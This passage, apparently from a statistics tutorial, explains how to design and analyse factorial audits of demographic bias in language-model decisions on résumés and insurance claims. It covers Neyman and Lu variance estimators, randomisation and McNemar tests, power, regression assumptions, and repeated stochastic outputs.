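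Some designs leave out a cell. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, matched 10,800 freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 pairs three times. On a ten-point scale, female names changed the average score by 0.002 and Arabic names by 0.001. The model weighed other attributes slightly differently by group. For example, it penalised a lack of experience 0.071 points less under Arabic male names than under European male ones. But the researchers used no Arabic female names, because such names are very rare among the platform's developers, so they could not test whether gender and ethnicity interact. A regression without an interaction term would still predict a score for Arabic women by adding the two separate effects, which assumes that they don't interact. Pashley and Bind warn that regressions fill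 in missing combinations this way without making the assumption visible.

### When candidates share a prompt

In field experiments, matched applications sent to the same employer can affect each other's results, a problem that separate calls to a model avoid. Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, pooled seven experiments in which employers had received several invented applications. Improving one applicant's characteristics also raised the response rate of the other applicants, by 31 percent as much as it raised the improved applicant's own rate. One possible reason is that employers hold more interviews when the applicants are stronger.

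Such spillovers distort a racial comparison. If a job gets two Black-named and two white-named applicants, each Black-named applicant has two white-named rivals and each white-named applicant has only one. When employers favour white names and spillovers are positive, the Black-named applicants gain more from their rivals, and the measured gap shrinks. Phillips estimates that correcting for this would raise measured discrimination by 19 percent on average. This figure assumes spillovers are proportional to direct effects, and he found signs that they sometimes are not. He recommends sending one application per job or assigning the names independently.

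The same problem arises when an auditor lists several candidates in one prompt, and if the model must choose a fixed number of them, the error can be in the opposite direction. Suppose a model must pick one of two equally qualified candidates, one with a white-associated name and one with a Black-associated name, and it picks the white-named candidate 55 percent of the time. The gap between their selection rates is 10 points. If both had white-associated names, each would be picked half the time, so changing one candidate's name to a Black-associated one lowers that candidate's chance by only 5 points, from 50 to 45 percent. With four cells and two candidates, each candidate also has 16 potential outcomes instead of four, because the outcome depends on the rival's cell as well as the candidate's own.

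The quantity being estimated therefore depends on the mix of candidates. In *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice* (2026), models selected and ranked candidates for 385,395 Chinese job advertisements. Women had 35 percent lower odds of selection than men and gained less from high grades, but such odds depend on who else is in the pool. In a preliminary test, Hoffmann and colleagues found that Gemini relied more on both skills and demographic traits when it ranked profiles side by side than when it scored them one at a time.

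An auditor should follow the format of the product under study. If the product scores applicants one at a time, each prompt should hold one candidate. If it ranks them, the auditor can draw each candidate's signals independently, to separate the effect of a candidate's own name from that of the rivals' names, and treat the whole prompt as the unit of analysis. The auditor also has to shuffle the candidates' order, because *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect it measured.

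### An audit of insurance claims

Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Binary*, used full crossing to test six models on vehicle insurance claims. Each of the 1,388 claims had a photograph of the accident and data such as the vehicle's cost and the coverage limits. The researchers varied three factors:

- the gender field, with the levels Male, Female, Non-binary and Not Specified
- whether the prompt included the claimant's name
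- whether it included a written account of the accident.

This 4 × 2 × 2 design has 16 cells, so each model received 22,208 prompts, for a total of 133,248 across the six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each prompt, the model assessed the damage, decided whether the claim was eligible and set a payout.

Four gender levels make six pairs. Comparing each pair under the four prompt versions, for three outcomes and six models, gives 432 tests. Nine gaps were significant after correction for multiple testing, and eight of them involved Non-binary or Not Specified. Seven of the nine came from GPT-4o, all in the amount paid.

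| Prompt included | Significant gaps in GPT-4o's payments |
|---|---|
| Name and account | Not Specified over Female by $157 and over Non-binary by $142 |
| Name only | Not Specified over Male by $147, over Female by $288 and over Non-binary by $242; Male over Female by $128 |
| Account only | Non-binary over Male by $236 |
| Neither | None |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one significant gap each, and the other three models had none. With both the name and the account in the prompt, none of the six models showed a significant gap between men and women, so an audit limited to that comparison would have missed the significant gaps in the other comparisons.

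Each gender level had a single name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor), so the gaps in prompts with names could come from the name "Taylor" as well as from the gender level "Not Specified".

The other limit is that a significant gap in one version and a non-significant gap in another do not show that the gaps differ. Huang and colleagues describe GPT-4o's bias as dependent on the prompt because its preference for Not Specified claimants was no longer significant once they removed the name. The p-value for the $157 gap with a name implies a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, of about $44. If the gap without a name were $60, with the same standard error, it would not be significant. But the $97 difference between the two gaps would not be significant either, because its standard error would be about $62 if the errors were independent. The researchers acknowledge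 that they would need to test the interactions directly to attribute the changes to names or accounts. Their design allows such tests because every claim appears in all 16 cells. For each claim, an analyst can subtract the gap without a name from the gap with one, and then average the results.

### Fractional designs

A fractional design uses a balanced selection of the cells, and researchers choose one when each cell takes a lot of resources to run. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied five changes to small language models. Each combination of changes required training a new model, so the study ran 16 of the 32 combinations, twice each.

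Testing only some of the cells makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. With race, gender and age, an auditor could keep only the four cells in which the age sign equals the race sign times the gender sign. The age column is then identical to the race-by-gender column, so a single number estimates the sum of the two effects. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, shows that every main effect in this half of the design is mixed with the interaction of the other two factors.

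In the invented eight-cell example, the four selected cells have yes shares of 40, 50, 45 and 15 percent. They give effects of −15 points for race, −10 for gender and −20 for age, each 5 points too negative. The other four cells give −5, 0 and −10. An auditor who ran only those other four would not detect the penalty on older Black women, because none of those cells includes them. Running both halves and averaging their effects gives the same estimates as the full design. NIST also recommends this method for separating effects that are mixed together in one half.

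An auditor looking for intersectional bias can't assume that interactions are small, which is the usual justification for using a fraction. Larger fractions reduce this problem. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes "Resolution V" designs, which keep main effects and two-factor interactions separate. With five factors, setting the fifth sign to the product of the other four achieves this with 16 cells, so crossing 400 cases takes 6,400 calls instead of 12,800. This design still mixes each two-factor interaction with a three-factor one.

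### Balance in an audit of 400 résumés

Suppose an auditor has 400 résumés for the same job and varies a race signal and a gender signal, using many names for each group. The auditor randomly assigns 100 résumés to each of the four combinations of race and gender. Each résumé goes to the model once, in its own prompt, and gets one yes-or-no answer.

The auditor sees 400 of the 1,600 potential outcomes. The auditor estimates the race effect by comparing 200 answers with the other 200, then regroups the same 400 answers to estimate the gender effect. The second factor therefore needs no extra calls. The interaction, which is the difference between the race gap among women and the race gap among men, has about twice the chance error of the overall race gap. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall gap would therefore take about four times as many résumés.

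The comparison is fair only if the groups get similar résumés. Suppose that, whatever the name, 200 strong résumés each get a yes 80 percent of the time and 200 weak ones 20 percent of the time. An auditor who works through a folder sorted by date might put Black-associated names on 90 strong résumés and 110 weak ones, and White-associated names on the other 110 strong and 90 weak. The expected yes rates are then 47 percent for Black-associated names and 53 percent for White-associated names, a gap of 6 points even though the model ignores names. If early applicants tend to be stronger, using a larger folder sorted the same way would not remove the gap.

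Random assignment prevents systematic imbalance, but some imbalance still arises by chance. With these 400 résumés, the uneven split of strong and weak ones alone would produce a race gap with a standard deviation of about 3 points. An auditor can remove this variation by full crossing or, if they can rate the résumés beforehand, by randomly assigning 50 strong and 50 weak ones to each cell.

A model's choice between candidates can depend on how their résumés are presented, even when their qualifications are equal. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept candidates' qualifications fixed and changed only presentation, such as wording, structure and polish. These changes reversed 29.6 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's choices between pairs of candidates and 41.4 percent of Mistral-7B's. An auditor who writes one résumé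 for the Black-associated names and an equally good one for the white-associated names may therefore be measuring the difference in writing.

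## Estimating effects and their uncertainty for yes-or-no decisions

The auditor sent 100 of the 400 résumés under each combination of race and gender signals and now has 400 answers. Suppose the shares of yes answers are as follows.

| Names | Male | Female | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Black-associated | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The measured race effect is 0.46 − 0.52 = −0.06, meaning that yes answers were 6 percentage points less common under Black-associated names. The gender effect is +0.04 and the interaction is zero. The auditor needs to know how much chance could have changed these estimates. We assume for now that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so chance enters only through which résumé got which name. Real models often give different answers to the same prompt, and some of the formulas below then fail.

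### The exact variance

The auditor estimates each effect by putting the observed shares into the table of signs, in place of the shares that all 400 résumés would have produced in each cell. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, proved that this estimate is correct on average, as in the four-case example, and derived its exact variance. With N cases, n of them in a given cell, and K factors, the variance is

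(1 / 2^(2(K−1))) × sum over cells of (S²_cell / n) − S²_effect / N.

S²_cell measures how much the cases differ within a cell. For yes-or-no answers it equals p(1−p) × N/(N−1), where p is the share of all N cases that would get a yes in that cell. It is largest when p is one half and zero when every case would get the same answer. The formula divides S²_cell by n because an average over more cases is more precise. With two factors, the fraction in front is 1/4, because each effect is half of a signed sum of cell averages and halving a quantity divides its variance by four.

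S²_effect is the variance of the race effect across cases. A case's race effect is its average answer under the two Black-associated names minus its average answer under the two white-associated names.

We can check this with the four-case table from the beginning. The four values of S²_cell are 1/3, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3, and a quarter of their sum is 0.2917. The individual race effects are 0 for cases A and D and −0.5 for B and C, so S²_effect is 0.0833, and dividing by the number of cases, four, gives 0.0208. The variance is therefore 0.2917 − 0.0208 = 0.2708. The estimates from the 24 possible assignments, which range from −1 to +1, have exactly this variance.

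*A First Course in Causal Inference* explains why an estimate varies less when the signal affects cases differently. Suppose chance puts unusually strong résumés under the Black-associated names, which raises that group's share of yes answers. If those résumés would also have done well under white-associated names, the white-associated group has lost some of its best résumés and its share falls. Both errors push the measured gap in the same direction. But if the résumés that do well under one kind of name tend to do badly under the other, the two errors partly cancel.

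### Why the auditor cannot see the individual effects

The auditor cannot calculate the race effect for a single résumé, because that requires the résumé's answers in all four cells and this design supplies only one. The auditor also cannot infer it from the cell shares, because very different sets of individual effects can produce the same shares.

Two lists of 400 résumés can both have a 50 percent share of yes answers in every cell and an average race effect of zero, even though the name affects decisions on only one of them. On the first list, 200 résumés get a yes under any name and the other 200 always get a no. On the second, 200 résumés get a yes only under a Black-associated name and the other 200 only under a white-associated name.

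With the list of consistent answers, the estimated race effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across random assignments. With the other list, the estimate is always zero. If 110 of the résumés that need a Black-associated name happen to get one, then 110 of those that need a white-associated name also get one, and the two groups tie. An auditor who finds no gap in a single experiment cannot tell which kind of list produced it. Aronow, Green and Lee (2014), in *Sharp Bounds on the Variance in Randomized Experiments*, point out that, for a fixed list of cases, the variance generally cannot be estimated without bias, even with a very large sample.

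### Neyman's estimator

Neyman's solution was to drop the term that nobody can estimate. For yes-or-no answers, his variance estimator is

(1 / 2^(2(K−1))) × sum over cells of p(1−p) / (n−1),

where p is now the observed share of yes answers in the cell. Dividing by n−1 instead of n corrects for the fact that a sample's spread around its own average is slightly too small. Each cell needs at least two cases.

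In the 400-résumé audit, the four values of p(1−p) are 0.2500, 0.2484, 0.2464 and 0.2496, which add up to 0.9944. Dividing by 99 and then by 4 gives a variance of 0.00251. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.050, or 5 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.158 to 0.038. The audit is therefore compatible with a penalty of nearly 16 points for Black-associated names, with no effect, and with an advantage of almost 4 points. It does not establish a bias, and showing that the model has none would take an equivalence test and a more precise estimate.

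The standard error does not depend on which groups' rates are added and which are subtracted, so it is the same for the gender effect and the interaction as for the race effect. The interval for the gender effect runs from −0.058 to 0.138, and the interval for the interaction runs from −0.098 to 0.098. The difference between the race gaps among women and men is twice the interaction, so its interval is twice as wide.

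Neyman's variance estimator omits the subtracted term S²_effect/N, so on average it is too large by that amount. This makes it conservative, meaning that in large samples the 95 percent interval contains the true effect for at least 95 percent of the possible assignments. The estimator is exactly right on average only when the signal has the same effect on every case. A 6-point effect on yes-or-no answers can't meet that condition, because with two factors each résumé's race effect must be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, never −0.06.

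*A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates an experiment with numerical outcomes in which 60 of 100 units receive a treatment. The simulation keeps the same set of outcomes under each condition but pairs the two sets in three different ways.

| Relation between a unit's two outcomes | True variance | Average estimated variance | Intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect on every unit | 0.036 | 0.036 | 94.7% |
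| Unrelated | 0.020 | 0.036 | 98.9% |
| High under one condition, low under the other | 0.007 | 0.036 | 100% |

Language-model audits are usually closer to the top row, because a strong résumé tends to get a yes under most names. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that the problem shrinks as the number of factors grows. If answers have the same variance in every cell and a correlation of ρ between any two cells, the true variance with K factors is 1 − (1−ρ)/2^K times its value under uniform effects. When ρ is 0.5, this ratio is 75 percent with one factor, 87.5 percent with two and 98 percent with five.

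The excess disappears if the 400 résumés are a random sample from a much larger population, such as all future applicants, and the auditor wants to draw conclusions about that population. The average effect in the sample then differs by chance from the average in the population, which adds S²_effect/N to the variance. This equals the amount Neyman left out, so his estimator is correct on average for the population. Aronow and colleagues note that the usual formula for comparing two independent groups gives the same answer.

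### Lu's correction

For yes-or-no answers, the shares give some information about the individual effects. If a signal changes the average by 6 points, the individual effects cannot all be equal, so S²_effect must be above zero. Lu worked out the smallest value S²_effect can have for designs with any number of factors.

The proof starts from one case. Count its yes answers in the cells with a plus for the factor, and subtract its yes answers in the cells with a minus. The result, d, is a whole number, and the case's individual effect is d/2^(K−1). The square of a whole number is never smaller than its absolute value, so d² ≥ |d|. In terms of effects, this means that

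(individual effect)² ≥ |individual effect| / 2^(K−1).

Averaging over the cases gives a minimum for the average squared effect, which is at least |average effect| / 2^(K−1). A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so S²_effect is at least

N/(N−1) × (|average effect| / 2^(K−1) − average effect²).

Lu divides this minimum by N and subtracts it from Neyman's estimate. The improved estimator is therefore Neyman's estimate minus

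max(|effect| / 2^(K−1) − effect², 0) / (N−1),

with the measured effect in place of the true one. The maximum with zero is there because a variance cannot be negative.

The minimum equals the true S²_effect when d is 0 or 1 for every case, or 0 or −1 for every case. This means the signal never helps one case and hurts another, and never changes a case's count by more than one yes. The four-case table meets this condition, since a Black-associated name removes one yes from each of B and C and leaves A and D unchanged. The minimum there is 4/3 × (0.25/2 − 0.25²) = 0.0833, which equals the variance of the individual effects. In most audits the condition fails for at least some cases, so the improved estimator is still somewhat conservative.

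For the 400 résumés, the correction is (0.03 − 0.0036)/399 = 0.00007. It lowers the standard error from 0.0501 to 0.0494, and the interval becomes −0.157 to 0.037. This change is too small to affect the conclusion.

The correction can be larger in other audits. Lu (2018), in *Sharpening randomization-based causal inference for 2^2 factorial designs with binary outcomes*, studied a design of this size, with 100 cases in each of four cells, and drew 5,000 random sets of results. The correction cut the estimated variance by more than 10 percent in 13 percent of them, and by 20.5 percent at most. It matters most when yes answers are rare or nearly universal, because Neyman's estimate is then small. In a trial of counselling for 755 smokers, where between 7 and 18 percent of each cell quit, the correction reduced the variance estimate by 8 percent but narrowed the interval for the effect of counselling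 only from 3.5–12.9 points to 3.7–12.7.

In simulations with 800 cases, Lu compared 18 sets of potential outcomes. Neyman's estimator was too large by 19 to 45 percent, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 96.5 to 98.2 percent of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained the true effect 95.6 to 98.0 percent of the time, so they were still wide enough.

Ding and Dasgupta (2015) derived the one-factor version of the correction in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*. It equals |effect| × (1 − |effect|) / (N−1) and is exact when the signal changes answers in only one direction. With 20 cases per group and yes shares of 75 and 25 percent, it reduces the variance estimate by almost a third. But they warn that the corrected estimate can be too small in small samples, because chance differences inflate the measured effect and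 therefore the correction.

Aronow and colleagues provide a similar bound for any kind of outcome, so an auditor could use it for ratings from 1 to 5. In a fundraising experiment with 1,561 people, the bound reduced the variance estimate by 7 percent, about as much as adding 100 participants would have.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, researchers rarely use such improvements, partly because standard software already produces Neyman's estimate and partly because it remains valid under other assumptions. The second reason matters for audits because Lu's correction applies only to the listed cases. An auditor who subtracts it and then generalises to future applicants will report an interval that is too narrow.

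### How many cases an audit needs

The power of an audit is the chance that it finds a statistically significant effect if a true effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, which requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80 percent of estimates to pass the threshold.

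To detect a 6-point effect, the standard error therefore has to be 0.06/2.8 = 0.0214. When about half of the answers are yes, Neyman's formula for two factors gives a standard error of roughly 1/(2√n), with n cases per cell. Solving for n gives about 545 cases per cell, or 2,180 in all.

| True effect | Cases per cell | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 784 |
| 6 points | 545 | 2,180 |
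| 3 points | 2,180 | 8,720 |
| 2 points | 4,905 | 19,620 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cases. If only about 10 percent of the answers are yes, rather than 50 percent, p(1−p) is 0.09 instead of 0.25, and an audit needs about 36 percent as many cases to detect a gap of the same number of percentage points. However, a 6-point gap is much larger relative to a 10 percent yes rate, and the real gap may well be smaller.

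With 400 résumés, the audit has only about a 22 percent chance of detecting a 6-point effect. If it did detect the effect, it would overstate it by more than 60 percent, because a measured gap has to reach 9.8 points to be significant.

### The randomisation test

The interval above assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when yes answers are very rare. If no case in any cell gets a yes, Neyman's formula gives a standard error of zero. Ronald Fisher devised a test that does not need this approximation. Its null hypothesis is that the signal does not change the answer for any individual case.

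Under this hypothesis, a résumé that got a yes under a Black-associated name would also have got one under a white-associated name. The auditor can therefore work out what every other assignment of the race signals would have produced:

1. Keep each résumé's answer and gender signal as they are.
2. Shuffle the race labels among the résumés with male names, and separately among those with female names.
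3. Recalculate the race gap.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

That share is the p-value. In the example, Black-associated names got 92 yes answers and white-associated names got 104. A gap of 6 points or more occurs in about 27 percent of shuffles, so the observed gap is not unusual. Ding and Dasgupta show that when an auditor varies a single factor, the randomisation test has the same form as Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables. The auditor then needs no simulation.

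Fisher's hypothesis, that no case has an effect, is stronger than the hypothesis behind Neyman's interval, that the average effect is zero. If a name helps as many résumés as it hurts, the average effect is zero but Fisher's hypothesis is false. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) shows that Neyman's test can reject its hypothesis when Fisher's test does not, even though a nonzero average effect means that at least one case has an effect. In 1,000 simulated experiments with 70 units in one group and 30 in the other, this happened 62 times, and Fisher's test never rejected when Neyman's did not.

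The two tests estimate the variance differently. Ding derived the size of the difference, which depends on how unequal the groups are in size and spread, and on the square of the gap. With equal groups and a 6-point gap, the difference is less than half a percent of the variance. An auditor can therefore mostly avoid the paradox by putting the same number of cases in each cell.

### Full crossing and McNemar's test

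When the auditor sends every résumé under every signal, the auditor can see the effect on each one. Suppose the auditor sends each of the 400 résumés to the model twice, once with a white-associated name and once with a Black-associated name of the same gender, and gets the following answers.

| | Yes under Black-associated name | No under Black-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes under white-associated name** | 176 | 32 |
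| **No under white-associated name** | 8 | 184 |

The shares of yes answers are 52 and 46 percent, as before. The gap comes entirely from the 40 discordant pairs, those with two different answers, because the other 360 résumés got the same answer under both names. The gap is (32 − 8)/400 = 6 percentage points.

Under the hypothesis of McNemar's test, changes in the two directions are equally likely, so the 40 pairs should split about evenly, like 40 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

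(32 − 8) / √(32 + 8) = 3.8,

which is far beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. The exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The auditor can obtain the same p-value by randomly swapping the two answers within each pair, many times over, and counting how often the gap is at least 6 points in either direction.

The standard error of the gap is √(32 + 8 − (32 − 8)²/400) / 400 = 0.0155, and the 95 percent interval is −0.090 to −0.030. The same 6-point gap was not significant when each résumé received one name, because differences in résumé strength then added a lot of noise. With discordant pairs this rare, an audit would need only about 215 résumés, or 430 calls, for 80 percent power to detect a 6-point gap.

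For the GPT-3.5-turbo audit by Gao and colleagues, McNemar's statistic is 13.6, and the 2.12-point gap has an interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points. Both calculations assume that the 24,024 pairs are independent, but each job posting appeared in about four of them. If a posting influences which way the model's answers change, the true uncertainty is larger.

The meaning of the test depends on where the randomness comes from. *A First Course in Causal Inference* derives McNemar's test for pairs of different people, where a coin toss decides who is treated. A fully crossed audit has no coin toss, so if the model's answers are fixed, the gap among these 400 résumés is exactly 6 points. Fisher's hypothesis needs no test either, because a single discordant pair disproves it. The p-value and the interval are then useful only for a wider population from which the résumés are a random sample. The hypothesis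 is that changing the name helps and hurts equally often in that population.

The method extends to four cells. The auditor calculates each résumé's race effect from its four answers, then takes the average and standard deviation of the 400 effects. The standard error of the average effect, as an estimate for the wider population, is the standard deviation divided by √400. Its square is S²_effect/N, which Neyman's method has to leave out when each résumé has only one answer.

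### What regression models assume

Many auditors analyse their results with regression, which fits an equation that predicts the answer from the signals. Lu (2016), in *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs*, proved that a linear regression can exactly reproduce Neyman's analysis when each case enters only one cell. The regression must include all the factors, coded as −1 and +1, and all their interactions. It must also use HC2 standard errors, which allow the spread of the answers to differ between cells. Each coefficient is half of the corresponding factorial effect, so the auditor doubles both the coefficient and its standard error.

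Ordinary regression standard errors assume that the spread is the same in every cell. Lu shows that they are still correct for each effect if every cell has the same number of cases. They can be badly wrong when the numbers differ. Suppose the model says yes to 10 percent of 300 résumés with white-associated names and 50 percent of 100 résumés with Black-associated names. The ordinary standard error of the difference is about 4.2 percentage points, while Neyman's is 5.3, because the ordinary formula gives too little weight to the noisy answers in the smaller group.

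Dasgupta and colleagues object more broadly to starting from a linear model. Such a model defines the effect as a parameter of an equation, usually for an imaginary infinite population, so it is unclear which units the result refers to. It also typically assumes that a factor affects all units alike. They suggest that this approach worked well in factories, where experimenters control conditions closely and care about future production, but suits social and medical experiments less well.

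With full crossing, several answers come from the same résumé, so they may be correlated. In a regression, treating the 800 answers in the McNemar example as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 points for the race gap, more than twice the correct 1.6. Clustering the standard errors by résumé accounts for this correlation.

Logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, models the odds of a yes, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. In the example, the odds under Black-associated names are 0.79 times those under white-associated names. Unless the model includes all the interactions, it assumes that the signals multiply the odds by constant factors. The auditor must also convert the result into percentage points to estimate the factorial effect. A randomisation test can use the logistic coefficient in place of the gap, and the test's p-value is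 valid even if the logistic model is wrong.

Mixed models give each résumé its own baseline and treat it as a random draw, usually from a normal distribution. In the simplest version, a signal shifts every résumé by the same amount on the mixed model's scale. The auditor can let the shift vary between résumés, but must then assume a distribution for it too. Mixed models can also treat the names as random draws, so that the standard error reflects the choice of both names and résumés. This helps an auditor who wants to generalise beyond the names tested, but only if those names resemble a random sample of the names in each group.

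## When the same prompt can give different answers

The formulas so far use one fixed answer for each case in each cell. In *Rejoinder to Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin traces this convention to Neyman, who treated only the assignment as random. Rubin prefers to treat the potential outcomes as random variables, which fits a language model whose answer to a prompt can vary.

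To allow for answers that vary when the same prompt is repeated, let p_ij be the decision probability of case i in cell j. If the answer is fixed, p_ij is 0 or 1. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) uses the same setup for language models that stand in for human participants in online experiments.

Suppose case B from the four-case table has these probabilities of a yes.

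| Case B | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Black-associated | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The race effect on the probability is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. If the model draws one answer in each cell, the effect in those four answers can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. It is positive about 14 percent of the time, which would suggest that the Black-associated names had helped. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions like these two can give effects with different signs even for the same sample.

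### Three possible targets

An auditor of a model with random answers can estimate the race effect in any of these:

- the drawn answers, meaning the answers the listed cases get on one occasion, with one answer per cell
- the decision probabilities of the listed cases
- the decision probabilities of a wider population of cases.

A school district that screened 400 applicants once, last spring, needs the drawn answers if it wants to know what happened to those people. If it wants to know how the model treats such a list in general, it needs the decision probabilities, because another run would produce different answers. To predict next year's hiring, it needs the wider population and must also assume that the provider keeps the model unchanged.

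Bynum and colleagues make a similar distinction for a trial of a new school curriculum. The researchers may care about the pupils who took part, at the time they took part, or about similar pupils in general. Test scores also vary partly because a pupil's performance on the day is random. One trial often cannot separate these sources of variation, so Bynum and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to report estimates for several targets.

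*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) names two of the sources of noise. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to a given question, and data noise comes from having only a sample of the possible questions. An auditor can measure prediction noise by rerunning the same prompts, but this doesn't reduce data noise.

### The variance with one draw per case

Suppose the auditor randomly assigns each of N cases to one cell, with n cases in a given cell, and independently draws one answer per case. The variance of the estimated effect then has two parts, by the law of total variance.

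1. Imagine that the auditor could see the probabilities p_ij themselves instead of yes-or-no answers. The estimate would still vary with the assignment, and the exact formula for fixed outcomes gives its variance, with probabilities in place of answers.
2. For any one assignment, the yes-or-no draws add noise. A single draw has variance p_ij(1 − p_ij), so a cell's share of yes answers has an average noise variance of m_cell/n, where m_cell is the mean of p_ij(1 − p_ij) over all N cases.

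Adding the two parts gives

(1 / 2^(2(K−1))) × sum over cells of (S²_cell + m_cell) / n − S²_effect / N.

Here S²_cell is the variance of the decision probabilities across cases in that cell, and S²_effect is the variance across cases of the effect on the probability.

Neyman's estimator needs no change. It uses the sample variance of the answers within each cell, which reflects both the differences between cases and the randomness of the draws, and which equals S²_cell + m_cell on average. The estimator therefore exceeds the true variance by S²_effect/N on average, as it did with fixed answers, so it stays conservative.

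The size of the standard error also stays the same. If half the cases have a 0.9 probability of a yes and half have a 0.1 probability, the variance across cases is 0.16 and the mean of p_ij(1 − p_ij) is 0.09. The total variance is 0.25, the same as when half the cases always get a yes and half always get a no. The auditor of the 400 résumés would report a standard error of 5 percentage points either way.

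The three targets differ in what has to be subtracted. In the table, V is the sum over cells in the formula above, multiplied by the fraction in front of it, and M is the sum of the m_cell values multiplied by the same fraction.

| Target | Variance of the estimate around it | Neyman's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn answers of the listed cases | V − S²_effect/N − M/N, on average | Too large on average |
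| Decision probabilities of the listed cases | V − S²_effect/N | Too large on average, unless the effect is the same for every case |
| Decision probabilities in a wider population | V | Right on average |

The top row assumes that a case's answers in different cells are independent draws. The last row requires the listed cases to be a random sample of the wider population. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2024) gives the corresponding results for fixed outcomes.

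### Where Lu's correction fails

The proof of Lu's correction relies on each case's count of yes answers changing by a whole number, but probabilities can change by fractions. If a name lowers the probability of a yes by 0.2 in every case, the effect does not vary across cases and the variance estimate is already right, but the correction still subtracts from it.

Aronow and colleagues warn that their own bounds have this limit, because the bounds "presuppose deterministic potential outcomes". They note that the total variance is larger when outcomes are random, and that estimating it requires further assumptions, such as independence between units. They do not work out how much the error matters for a yes-or-no audit, but a small example gives a rough idea.

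Suppose an audit has 200 cases and varies one factor, the kind of name, with 100 cases given each kind. Every case has a 0.6 chance of a yes with a white-associated name and a 0.4 chance with a Black-associated one.

- The true variance is 0.24/100 + 0.24/100 = 0.0048, so the standard error is 0.069. Neyman's estimator is right on average.
- The one-factor correction, from Ding and Dasgupta, is |effect| × (1 − |effect|)/(N − 1) = 0.16/199 = 0.0008.
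- The corrected variance is about 0.0040, and the corrected standard error is about 0.063.

The 95 percent intervals built from the corrected standard error contain the true effect of −0.2 only about 93 percent of the time. A larger audit would not help, because the variance and the correction shrink at the same rate.

The error grows with the gap between the two probabilities. When they lie equally far above and below one half, as they do here, the correction removes a share g/(1 + g) of the variance, where g is the size of the gap. The intervals still cover about 94.3 percent of the time at a gap of 6 points, but about 89 percent at 50 points. Most measured gaps in audits are small, so both the harm and the benefit of the correction are usually slight. An auditor who wants a result about decision probabilities should use the ordinary Neyman estimator.

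Lu's theorem is sound. The drawn answers are whole numbers, so the correction remains valid for an auditor who wants to estimate only the effect in those answers. In the example, with independent draws, the estimate has a standard error of 0.049 around that effect, so an interval based on 0.063 is wider than necessary.

### Repeated answers are not new cases

If an auditor runs each of 200 cases ten times, the sample still has only 200 cases. Treating the outputs as 2,000 independent observations is a mistake that biologists and statisticians call pseudo-replication.

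Suppose the auditor puts each of the 200 cases in one arm, 100 under each kind of name, and draws ten answers per case. The model ignores names and answers yes with probability 0.9 in half the cases and 0.1 in the other half. The average of ten draws from one case has a variance across cases of 0.16 + 0.09/10 = 0.169. With 100 cases per arm, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.169/100) = 0.058. An analyst who treats the 1,000 answers in each arm as independent gets √(2 × 0.25/1,000) = 0.022, which is 2.6 times too small. That analyst would find a significant race gap about 45 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

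More repeats make the mistake worse. With 100 draws per case, the incorrect standard error falls to 0.007, but the true one is still 0.057 because the auditor has the same 200 cases and chance still decides how many of the strong ones go to each arm.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a general formula for the inflation, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. With R answers per case, the variance is 1 + ρ(R − 1) times the value from the pooled formula, where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same case. In the example, ρ is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so the factor is 1 + 0.64 × 9 = 6.76, the square of 2.6.

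Persson and colleagues express the same limit as an effective sample size. Let λ be the noise variance of a single draw divided by the variance between cases, here 0.09/0.16 = 0.56. With R draws each, n cases are equivalent to n/(1 + λ/R) cases whose probabilities the auditor knows exactly. For 100 cases, the effective sample size is 64 with one draw each and 95 with ten, and it cannot exceed 100 however many draws the auditor takes.

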